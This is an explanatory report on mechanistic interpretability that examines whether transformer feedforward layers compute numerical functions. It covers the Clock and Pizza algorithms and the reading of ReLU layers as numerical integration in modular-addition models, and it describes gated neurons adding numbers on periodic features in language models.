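# Whether transformer feedforward layers implement interpretable numerical computations

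## What a feedforward layer computes and how claims about it are tested

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information between the positions of tokens (the words, word pieces and numbers that make up a text). A feedforward layer, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, then processes each position separately. Feedforward layers hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) counted 8d² parameters per block in the feedforward layer and 4d² in the attention layer, where d is the length of the vector the model keeps at each position.

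Researchers disagree about what feedforward layers compute when a model handles numbers. Some think a layer approximates a definite mathematical function, such as an integral or a sum computed on circles. Others think it works as a lookup table, or as a large collection of simple rules that can't be reduced to a shorter formula. Still others think such descriptions go beyond the evidence. In this report, a *reading* of a layer is any description of what it computes as a function, a table or a set of rules.

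Two practical aims depend on a good interpretation. One is anomaly detection, which means noticing that a model has reached an output by an unusual internal route. The other is a worst-case guarantee, a proof about how the model behaves on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that an interpretation may be useless for both if it skips the nonlinear part of the network. They reason that a chain of k linear steps, each an m-by-m matrix, collapses into a single matrix of m² numbers, but if there is a nonlinear step between each matrix and the next, all km² numbers matter. An interpretation that treats the feedforward layer as a black box does not constrain those numbers, and each one allows behaviour that the interpretation does not rule out.

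### The layer, neuron by neuron

Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, and adds its output back to the same vector. A plain feedforward layer computes

output = W_out · ReLU(W_in x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, a vector of d numbers. The matrix W_in has one row for each neuron, and multiplying it by x gives the dot product of x with each row. ReLU replaces the negative results with zero, which gives the neurons' activations. W_out has one column of d numbers for each neuron, and multiplying it by the activations gives a vector the size of the residual stream. The equation omits bias terms and normalisation, as interpretability papers often do. A layer usually has more neurons than x has entries. The language model that Geva and colleagues studied had d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, and the small arithmetic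 models of Yip and colleagues had d = 128 and 512 neurons.

A matrix times a vector is a sum of the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. So if r_i is the row of W_in for neuron i and w_i its column of W_out, the same layer is

output = Σ_i ReLU(r_i · x) w_i

A neuron is therefore a pair of vectors. It *reads* along r_i and *writes* along w_i. Since w_i is fixed, the input determines only how much of it is added to the sum. Geva and colleagues call r_i a key and w_i a value, and treat the pair as an entry in a memory. In their model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons.

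Simple neurons can together compute a function that none of them computes alone. For example, if two neurons read along r and −r and both write along w, they contribute ReLU(r · x)w and ReLU(−r · x)w, which sum to |r · x|w. Examining either neuron separately would not reveal this absolute value. Interpretations that describe a layer as an integral or a sum rely on dozens or hundreds of neurons combining in this way.

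In a network with a single block, the weighted sum almost directly determines the answer. A final matrix, W_U, turns the residual stream into logits, the scores of the possible outputs before the model converts them to probabilities. Yip and colleagues multiply W_U and W_out to get a single matrix, W_L, so the logit for answer c is approximately Σ_i (W_L)_ci · ReLU(r_i · x). This is approximate because x also reaches W_U directly, around the feedforward layer, though that path contributes little in these models. Each neuron adds a fixed weight times its activation to the logit of each answer. In a deep language model, later layers transform the sum further, so the link from neuron to answer is less direct.

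Most current open-weight models use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which the activations come from a product of two linear maps. The version that caught on, SwiGLU, is

output = (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x) W_down

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W_down does the same job as W_out, but it is on the right of the product, so it has one row per neuron instead of one column. The gated layer has three matrices and the plain layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The gated layer still predicted missing text better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU, where lower is better). He offered no explanation for the gain and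 credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that adopted SwiGLU.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a gated neuron using three vectors, a gate vector g_i, an up vector u_i and a down vector d_i. The neuron adds SiLU(g_i · x) · (u_i · x) · d_i to the residual stream. The layer's output is still a weighted sum of the neurons' down vectors, but each weight is now a product of two readouts and can be strongly negative. This matters for arithmetic because much of the exact mathematics in this field concerns small ReLU networks, while the language models that researchers compare them with often have multiplication built into every neuron. A mechanism that explains one may not explain the other.

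### Numbers on circles

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. With p = 59, which Yip and colleagues used in their experiments, 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. The task suits interpretability research because its 59² = 3,481 input pairs are few enough to check completely, and a one-layer transformer can learn to get all of them right.

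Wrapping around suggests a circle. To place a number n on a circle of period T, turn through n/T of a full revolution and record the two coordinates of the point, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Numbers that differ by a multiple of T land on the same point, so the circle records the remainder of n after division by T. A network has a *Fourier feature* of period T if two directions in its activation space hold these two coordinates. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company where several of the authors of *Arithmetic in the Wild* work, uses 17 as its example:

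| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Cosine and sine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |

The numbers 17 and 27 have the same positions on these three circles, which have periods 2, 5 and 10. They have different positions on a circle of period 100, but 17 and 18 are only 3.6° apart there, compared with 180° on the circle of period 2. Goodfire suspects that this difference in spacing is why a language model keeps circles with short periods as well as long ones, but calls the question open. The circles of period 2 and 5 aren't needed to identify a number uniquely, since the remainder after division by 10 already determines the remainders for 2 and 5.

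To add two numbers on a circle, add their angles. For 6 + 8 the circle of period 2 gives 0 + 0 = 0, the circle of period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle of period 10 gives 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps to 4. Each circle handles its own small problem without any carrying between them. The difficulty is that a network holds coordinates and has no direct access to the angles, and the coordinates of a summed angle involve products:

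cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

No linear map applied to the coordinates of the two numbers can produce those products. Some nonlinear part of the network has to compute them, or something that serves the same purpose, and the feedforward layer is an obvious candidate. The first two views differ on whether and how it does so.

### Four tests on one prompt

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on sums of numbers from 1 to 100. An example is the prompt "6+8=", for which the correct answer is 14. Most of their evidence concerns the last position in the prompt, where the model has to predict the answer.

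A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations, plus a constant, fitted to predict some quantity. For the sum on the circle of period 10, one probe should return cos(2π · 14/10) = −0.81 on this prompt and a second should return the matching sine, 0.59. Researchers fit both probes on many prompts, without changing the model, and check how close the predictions are to the true values. The fit tests whether a linear map can recover the quantity from the activations. Feucht and colleagues fitted such pairs for every period from 1 to 150 and could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits similar probes at all 32 layers of the model and scores each by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

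*Ablation* removes a component to see what the model loses. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero while the model processes "6+8=". Mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, which erases whatever was specific to 6 and 8 but keeps the component's usual contribution. If the model no longer answers 14, it needed what the researcher removed. To test whether the model needs a set of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, Feucht and colleagues zeroed them, and accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. To test whether those neurons are enough to do the layer's share of the computation, they zeroed all the others in the layer, and accuracy fell only to 86%.

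*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "6+8=" and stores the output of layer 18 at the last position, then runs it on "2+3=" and puts the stored vector in the same place. If the answer changes from 5 to 14, the copied vector carried enough information about the first prompt to determine the answer. Researchers use this test to find where in the network the difference between two prompts is represented. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the effect as the change in an output score when the researcher sets one internal object to a new value and lets everything else run as before. The same formula covers ablation, which differs only in where the new value comes from.

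*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) patches part of a vector and learns which part. The researcher first writes down a hypothetical procedure with named variables, for instance "first number", "second number" and "sum". DAS then looks for a small subspace of the residual stream that behaves like one of those variables. If h_o is the vector for "2+3=" and h_c the vector for "6+8=", the patched vector is

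h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The formula swaps in the component of h_c that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest of h_o. Training adjusts R, and nothing else, until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The prediction depends on the variable. A subspace for "sum" should make the model answer 14, but a subspace for "first number" should make it answer 9, because 6 has replaced 2 and the 3 is still in place. Feucht and colleagues measure success as the share of test pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. The question for DAS is whether some part of the activations plays the role that the procedure assigns to a variable.

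### Three claims about a layer

Papers on this subject often move between three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the layer's outputs match some function. A researcher can establish this by comparing the outputs with the function's values, on every input if there are few enough. A match does not show how the layer computes the function. Written addition with carrying, a table of 10,000 stored sums and a set of rotations on circles all return 14 for 6 + 8. Yip and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work on modular addition. That work described the feedforward layer's inputs and outputs and found, by trying all inputs, that the outputs were a certain function of them, but it did not explain how the neurons computed that function.

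A stronger claim is that intermediate values inside the network match the steps of a procedure. For example, one set of activations holds the cosine of a, another holds the cosine of a + b, and so on in the right order. Probes can provide evidence for or against this claim. The third claim is that the model relies on those steps, so changing the intermediate values would change its answer in the predicted way. Testing this requires intervening on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this into a condition for saying that a network implements a procedure at all. For every intervention in a chosen set, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result into the procedure's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the procedure. In the example above, replacing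 the 2 with a 6 should lead to 9 in both the written procedure and Llama. Ablation alone supports none of the three claims about a particular function or procedure, because it shows that a component matters but not what it is used for.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) make the second and third claims measurable. For the second, they translate the network's activations into the terms of the proposed procedure and count how often these differ from the procedure's own values. For the third, they replace part of the network with the corresponding step of the procedure, translate that step's output back into activations, and count how often the model's final answer changes. They run each check on single steps and on whole chains of steps, because small errors can compound.

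The two counts can favor different descriptions. One test case is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, using 34 neurons in its last feedforward layer. The simpler of two descriptions of when those neurons fire mispredicted the firing pattern on about 31% of formulas, and the more elaborate one on about 18%. Yet substituting the simpler description into the model changed the final answer on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the elaborate one, so the substitution test alone would have favored the description that fits the neurons worse.

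To test a numerical reading, a researcher must also decide when two real numbers count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues ran their checks on Nanda and colleagues' well-known 2023 reading of a one-layer model that adds modulo 113. According to that reading, the model encodes a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them into the sine and cosine of a + b, and then scores each candidate c by a sum of cosines that peaks at the right answer. At the second step, Palumbo and colleagues first treated two sets of intermediate values as equal if they had the same effects on everything downstream, and found a perfect match. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place and compared them directly, the estimated error rate was 100%. They take the reading to be valid under the first standard, but acknowledge that the simple rounding does not capture some of the model's behaviour.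 The first standard does seem lenient for a claim about intermediate values, because it ignores any discrepancy that has no effect on the answer, and those discrepancies separate the second claim from the other two.

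## The case that a layer approximates an integral

The strongest evidence that a feedforward layer can compute a specific mathematical function comes from small transformers trained on modular addition. By the end of 2023, researchers had formulas for the layer's inputs and outputs in these models. Yip and colleagues proposed that the layer turns one into the other by numerically approximating an integral, with its neurons serving as the sample points.

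### Clock, Pizza and the missing step

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm, sketched earlier, by which a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, and it accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour. The model places each number n on several circles at once, at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. (If p = 59 and k = 12, consecutive numbers are 12/59 of a turn apart, or about 73°.) The attention and feedforward layers combine the coordinates of a and b into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), which takes products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The output weights then score each candidate answer c by

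cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step is linear because the weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed numbers for each c. The score reaches 1 only at the correct answer, but on any single circle some wrong answers come close, so the model adds the scores from five frequencies. The five waves peak together at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm.

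There is good evidence that the layer computes the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For each of the five frequencies w, one weighted sum of the neurons' activations matched the cosine and another matched the sine, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions from the activations, the loss rose from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation, and substituting the polynomials for the neurons raised the loss by only 3%.

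But those polynomials are curves fitted to the neurons' outputs, and nothing in the fit explains how a ReLU comes to resemble a product.

Part of the answer could lie in attention, which multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took this option away by fixing the attention weights at a constant, in models that add modulo 59. The feedforward layer then receives little more than the average of the two embeddings. On each circle the average is

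½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos u · (cos s, sin s)

where s = w(a + b)/2 and u = w(a − b)/2. This is a point inside the circle. Its direction gives half of the summed angle, and its distance from the centre, |cos u|, depends on how far apart a and b are. When cos u is negative, the point lies in the opposite direction, at s + 180°. Doubling the angle deals with both complications, since 2s is the full summed angle and 2(s + 180°) is the same angle plus a whole turn. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its score for c is

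|cos u| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock score times an extra factor. To test the formula, they cut a trained model's embeddings down to a single circle and looked at the logits it still produced. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of their variance and the Clock formula about 75%. (Whether these are really two algorithms is open to argument, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract one.)

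The extra factor is a weakness. For 40 + 13 at frequency 12, the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so |cos u| is 0.03 and this circle contributes almost nothing to the choice between answers. Other circles can make up for it. At frequencies 18, 21 and 22, the same pair has factors of 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98. In the model that Zhong and colleagues examined, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

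A ReLU layer could crudely double an angle with four neurons. Two opposed ReLU neurons make an absolute value, and Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At t = 22.5°, this difference is 0.54, while cos 2t is 0.71. Trained networks use a more accurate but much less tidy method. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons served a single circle. They listed the coefficients of all 44 and plotted the weighted sum, which closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2). The plot confirms that the neurons double the angle, but it doesn't explain why a sum with those particular coefficients should approximate a cosine.

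For a different activation function there was already a reason. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a network whose neurons square their input. He wrote down weights that solve the task, with each neuron reading a through cos(wa + φ₁), reading b through cos(wb + φ₂), and adding to the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + φ₃). The angles φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the neuron's phases, which shift its waves along the number line. With A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, the squared sum is

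(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) contains the sum of the two inputs, and its phase is φ₁ + φ₂. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying by the output weight produces a term ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) in which the phases cancel. Every other term keeps a phase. If the phases vary randomly across neurons, those terms average out as the number of neurons grows, while the cos(w(a + b − c)) terms add up. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives the same argument, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's weights as a solution in the limit of infinite width.

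Theory also gives a reason to expect the phase condition. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. If such a network maximizes the margin between the correct answer and the runner-up, then each neuron has a single frequency and satisfies φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The network must also have at least one neuron at every frequency, unlike the ReLU transformers, which use only a handful of frequencies.

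Yip and colleagues argue that none of the three papers explains how the neurons of a trained ReLU layer compute its outputs. Gromov gives a formula, but for neurons that square their input, and Yip and colleagues hold that he showed only that trained weights are roughly single-frequency. That last criticism is a little harsh, because Gromov also measured φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ in trained networks and found the values strongly peaked around zero, as his solution requires. He reports that the same weights also work with ReLU if the layer is wider, but his derivation depends on expanding a square, and a ReLU can't be expanded that way.

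### From neurons to an integral

The models in question have 512 neurons, p = 59 and attention fixed at ½ for each input. Because of the fixed attention, a neuron's input before the ReLU is close to the average of a function of a and the same function of b. Yip and colleagues split that function into waves of different frequencies. In their main model, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance for most neurons, so neuron i receives approximately

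r_i · ½[cos(wa + φ_i) + cos(wb + φ_i)] = r_i · cos u · cos(s + φ_i)

where r_i is a size and φ_i is the neuron's input phase. The neuron's effect on the logits is also close to a single wave, r′_i cos(wc + ψ_i), and almost always has the same frequency as the input. A neuron that began as 59 numbers on the way in and 59 on the way out is now a frequency, two sizes and two phases.

The output phase is about twice the input phase, ψ_i ≈ 2φ_i. At frequency 12, a line with slope 2 fits with an R² above 0.99. This relation is Gromov's condition for the case where both inputs have the same phase.

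The model's neurons fall into four groups, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Within a group, the factor cos u is common to all neurons, so it comes out of the ReLU as |cos u| and leaves its sign behind. The group adds to the logit of c

|cos u| · Σ_i m_i ReLU(±cos(s + φ_i)) cos(wc + 2φ_i)

where m_i combines the neuron's two sizes and the sign is that of cos u. Now sort the neurons by phase and draw a rectangle for each one, with m_i as its width and the rest of the term as its height. The rectangles trace a curve, and their total area approximates the area under it. Mathematicians call this kind of approximation quadrature. In a poster on the same work, Yip, Agrawal and Gross, in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, concede that they cannot describe the neurons compactly one by one, and look for a continuous function that captures the group. That function has an exact integral:

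∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the Clock score, and multiplying it by |cos u| gives the Pizza score. The quickest proof is a change of variable. Let θ = φ + s, so that φ = θ − s. Since 2s = w(a + b), the second factor becomes

cos(wc − w(a + b) + 2θ) = cos(2θ − δ) = cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ

with δ = w(a + b − c). The integrand repeats after a full turn, so shifting the limits changes nothing, and the integral still runs from −π to π. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. What remains is cos δ times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ. The ReLU removes everything outside −π/2 to π/2, and inside that range

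∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ · (2 − 2/3) = 2/3

which completes the proof. If cos u is negative, the ReLU acts on −cos(s + φ). Shifting φ by half a turn turns this back into the first case, and 2φ moves by a whole turn, so the result is the same.

The proof relies on ReLU(cos θ) being symmetric around zero and on the particular shape of ReLU, which gives the value 2/3. If the neurons squared their inputs, the same calculation would give π/2 instead, and the rest of the formula would not change. If they passed their inputs through unchanged, the calculation would give zero. The nonlinearity has to turn a wave into something that contains a wave of twice the frequency, which both ReLU and squaring do. The phase relation then lines up those doubled waves across neurons and cancels the rest. This connects the integral to Gromov's solution more closely than the dispute over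 evidence might suggest.

An example with very few neurons makes the approximation concrete (the numbers here are a separate calculation and don't come from the paper). Suppose a group has five neurons, with phases 72° apart, and give each rectangle a width of 2π/5. Take c to be the correct answer, so the exact integral is 2/3, or 0.667. If the peak of the cosine falls on one of the neurons, the values of θ are 0°, ±72° and ±144°:

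| θ | ReLU(cos θ) | cos 2θ | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| −72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| −144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.5 × 2π/5 = 0.628, an error of about 6%. The error varies with the input because different inputs move the peak relative to the neurons. The worst case is a peak 18° from the nearest neuron's phase, where the estimate is 0.739 and the error is about 11%.

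With four neurons the method fails. The sum is 1.57 if the peak falls on a neuron and 0 if it falls halfway between two. Doubling the phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives output phases of 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°, so all four neurons write along one line and can't produce a point anywhere else on the circle. Doubling the five phases gives five different directions, still evenly spread. So even this small case depends on how the phases are arranged, which a network has to learn in training.

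### How well trained models fit

In the main model, the layer closely approximates the integral. Yip and colleagues compared the weighted sum over neurons with the exact integral on every input and found an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They also derived looser bounds on this error from the weights alone.

That accuracy is better than the spacing of the phases would suggest. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Points scattered at random around a circle also have gaps with a standard deviation close to their mean, so the phases are only slightly more regular than chance, though Yip and colleagues take these figures to mean that they are roughly uniform. A mean gap of 0.054 implies about 116 neurons, and by a rough estimate 116 random phases with equal weights would typically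 miss the integral by about 30%, several times the trained network's error. The network's phases and sizes must be coordinated somehow, for instance by giving narrow rectangles to crowded neurons. Gromov saw something similar in squaring networks, where training found phases that cancelled the unwanted terms better than random ones. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the network allocates its rectangles, and leave the question to future work.

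They then trained the same architecture from 151 random seeds and repeated the main checks:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All neurons have the same main frequency at input and output | 100 of 151 models |
| Output phase follows twice the input phase at every key frequency (R² above 0.9) | 78 of those 100 |
| Gaps between phases have a mean larger than their standard deviation | 54 of those 100 |
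| Integration errors all below 0.1 | 295 of 358 pairs of model and frequency, from those 100 |

Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained models, which the results support if "most" means a clear majority. Of the 51 models that failed the frequency check, 27 had fewer than 10 mismatched neurons out of 512, so many nearly passed. But the error measurements exclude all 51, so how well the integral describes them is an open question. Only 54% of the models pass the spacing test, yet 82% of the pairs pass the error test. The spacing evidently doesn't have to be even for the approximation to be good, which again suggests that the sizes of the neurons compensate for uneven phases.

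Small differences in architecture might matter too. The derivation assumes that each neuron's input is close to a cosine. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of feedforward networks trained on this task look more like square waves, which jump between two values. In networks built by hand, square-wave input weights also gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU neurons, but lower accuracy with squaring neurons. This doesn't contradict the measurements of Yip and colleagues. The strongest frequency in a square wave carries only about 81% of its variance, and most neurons in their models are above 90%, so their neurons are closer to cosines. But the square-wave results suggest that the clean integrand is specific to this family of transformers, and that a ReLU network trained on the same task can learn a different shape.

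### Whether every wide layer is an integral

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still object that describing the layer as an integral adds nothing, because any sum over many neurons is the area of some set of rectangles. If we put the neurons of any layer in any order and call their position φ, the layer "approximates an integral" of whatever curve the rectangles trace.

Yip and colleagues set conditions that exclude this trivial version. A variable, here the phase, must place each neuron on a one-dimensional curve, and each neuron's weight must be roughly proportional to the gap between its neighbours on that curve. Neighbouring neurons must also behave almost alike on every input, so that the rectangles follow a continuous function. An arbitrary ordering of an arbitrary layer will generally fail this condition because adjacent neurons will be unrelated. The resulting integral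 must also have a value that someone can work out on paper. Here that value is (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), which has no terms for the 512 individual neurons.

The phase relation does most of the work, as a variation shows. Suppose the output phase of each neuron equalled its input phase, with everything else unchanged. The same change of variable then gives

(π/2) cos u cos(s − wc) = (π/4)[cos(w(a − c)) + cos(w(b − c))]

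Summed over several frequencies, these scores are highest at c = a and c = b. Such a network would approximate an integral just as well, but would output 40 or 30 for 40 + 30. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the contributions would mostly cancel. The general statement that "the layer approximates an integral" is therefore nearly uninformative, and the objection is correct to that extent. The more specific claim is that the neurons share one particular integrand and that their output phases are twice their input phases. Yip and colleagues measured both, and 22 of the 100 models they examined for the phase relation missed the threshold for at least one frequency.

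One might also object that real networks have finite width, so an explanation based on infinite width describes a different object. In *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts on the theory of very wide networks, Dmitry and Lauren reply that every interpretation compares a real model with an idealised one. They argue that the useful idealisations are simple enough to analyse and rich enough to contain the mechanism.

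Dmitry and Lauren's own example, modular addition, shows why it matters how the infinite-width limit is taken. The neural tangent kernel, the best-known version of the limit, leaves the early layers frozen near their random starting values. In the versions studied so far, such a network only memorises modular addition. In the mean-field limit, each neuron adapts to the combined effect of all the others. Dmitry and Lauren credit Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel with using this approach to predict the statistical distribution of the neurons in a two-layer network that learns modular addition. The circles and trigonometry follow from the theory without being assumed. The theory holds at infinite width, and experiments at large but realistic widths agree with it.

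This is only indirectly encouraging for the integral reading, because the theory concerns a different training method and loss function and so doesn't directly apply to the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained. Still, it makes it less surprising that a finite layer would behave like a sample from a continuous family of neurons. Infinite width alone doesn't determine the algorithm, since one limit gives a memoriser and the other gives a calculation on circles. For any actual model, support for the integral has to come from the measured phases, sizes and errors.

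### Why the logits look like Clock

The model's outputs pose a harder problem. If the layer computes the integral, the logits should follow the Pizza formula, including the factor |cos u|. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the full logits of their main model, which was supposed to be a Pizza model, and the Clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for Pizza. They took this as a sign that the analysis up to that point was "importantly incomplete".

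Their explanation starts from the small part of each neuron's input that the single-frequency description leaves out. The second-largest wave in a neuron almost always has twice the frequency of the main one. Neurons with main frequency 12 have a secondary frequency of 24, and neurons at 22 have 15, which is equivalent to 44 because cosines at k and 59 − k take the same values on whole numbers. The phase of the secondary wave is also regular, at about 2φ_i + π. The extra half turn makes the wave negative, so the input to the ReLU is closer to

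cos u cos(s + φ_i) − β cos 2u cos(2s + 2φ_i)

where β is the relative size of the secondary wave. Across the 100 models with matching frequencies, about 84% of neurons have their secondary wave at twice the main frequency.

To see what this does, split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. In the half x/2, which is linear, the main wave integrates to zero against cos(wc + 2φ), because their frequencies in φ differ. The secondary wave has the right frequency and survives. In the half |x|/2 the main wave dominates and gives the integral from before. Together the two halves give approximately

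[(2/3)|cos u| − (πβ/2) cos 2u] · cos(w(a + b − c))

The correction helps where Pizza is weak. When a and b lie opposite each other on the circle, cos u is close to 0 and cos 2u is close to −1, so the first term nearly disappears but the second adds to the score of the correct answer. When a and b lie close together, the second term lowers that score slightly, but the correct answer has a large enough margin there.

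Yip and colleagues also used the split for a direct test, fitting the formulas again to the contribution of the absolute-value half alone. This time Pizza had an R² of 0.99 and Clock 0.85, so the nonlinear half of the layer does produce Pizza logits, and the rest of the network changes how they look.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that even such a small secondary wave can reverse the ranking. If it has 15% of the main wave's amplitude, the bracket is proportional to |cos u| − 0.35 cos 2u. As the difference between a and b varies, this factor ranges from 0.35 to 0.71, while |cos u| alone ranges from 0 to 1. The new factor is therefore much closer to the constant factor in the Clock formula. For 40 + 13 at frequency 12, the secondary wave raises the factor from 0.03 to 0.38. Fitting the two formulas to logits of this shape gives an R² of 0.98 for Clock and 0.88 for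 Pizza, close to the measured values. A wave with 15% of the main amplitude accounts for only about 2% of the variance, which is compatible with the main frequency explaining more than 96%.

Zhong and colleagues had come close to this. They noticed that the circles in their Pizza model were accompanied by others at double the frequency, which they called accompanying pizzas, and they derived the same kind of term, −cos 2u cos(w(a + b − c)). But the model still reached 99.7% accuracy without the accompanying pizzas, so they suspected that these were mostly leftovers from early training. Accuracy measures only whether the correct answer has the highest logit. The fits to the logits also depend on how far ahead it is, and the doubled frequencies improve those fits a great deal.

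This explanation complicates the integral reading, because with a secondary wave inside the ReLU, the integral no longer reduces to the constant 2/3. Yip and colleagues show, however, that the change of variable still works. The input to the ReLU remains symmetric around θ = 0, so the sine term still vanishes, and the neurons compute cos(w(a + b − c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. The secondary frequencies change that factor but not the cosine wave that determines the answer.

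## The case that layers in language models add numbers with periodic features

The small transformers of the last section learned only modular addition. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, its sums don't wrap around, and it has dozens of layers that could share the computation. Several groups of researchers nevertheless argue that language models add in a similar way. On their account, the model represents each number as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feedforward layers combine the positions for a and b into the positions for a + b, and later layers convert these into an answer.

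### Multiplying with a gated neuron

Adding two angles takes products of coordinates, which a gated neuron can compute more directly than a ReLU neuron. Let α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T be the angles of the two numbers on a circle of period T. Suppose that a neuron's gate vector reads cos α and its up vector reads cos β, and ignore the SiLU function for the moment. The neuron's activation is then

cos α cos β = ½[cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)]

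The first term belongs to the sum. The second depends on the difference between a and b, and the layer has to get rid of it. A second neuron that reads the two sines computes

sin α sin β = ½[cos(α − β) − cos(α + β)]

If the down vectors of these two neurons point in opposite directions, the unwanted terms cancel and the layer writes cos(α + β). Two more neurons can supply sin(α + β), so four multiplying neurons are enough for one circle.

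Take 8 + 6 at period 10. Each unit is 36°, which puts 8 at 288° and 6 at 216°. The angles add up to 504°, or 144° after a full turn, and 144° is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. In coordinates:

| Product | Value for 8 + 6 |
| --- | --- |
| cos α cos β | 0.31 × −0.81 = −0.25 |
| sin α sin β | −0.95 × −0.59 = 0.56 |
| sin α cos β | −0.95 × −0.81 = 0.77 |
| cos α sin β | 0.31 × −0.59 = −0.18 |

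The first product minus the second is −0.81, the cosine of 144°. The third plus the fourth is 0.59, the sine of 144°.

A real gate passes its reading through SiLU, so the neuron doesn't compute an exact product. SiLU is the sum of two parts, SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2). The first part gives half of the desired product. The second has the same value for z and −z, so it can't distinguish cos α from −cos α, and it adds waves such as cos β and cos(2α + β) that don't help compute the sum. In the example, the first neuron would output −0.14, where a pure product gives −0.25. If the gate readings are large, SiLU behaves much like ReLU, and the neuron outputs almost nothing on half of its inputs.

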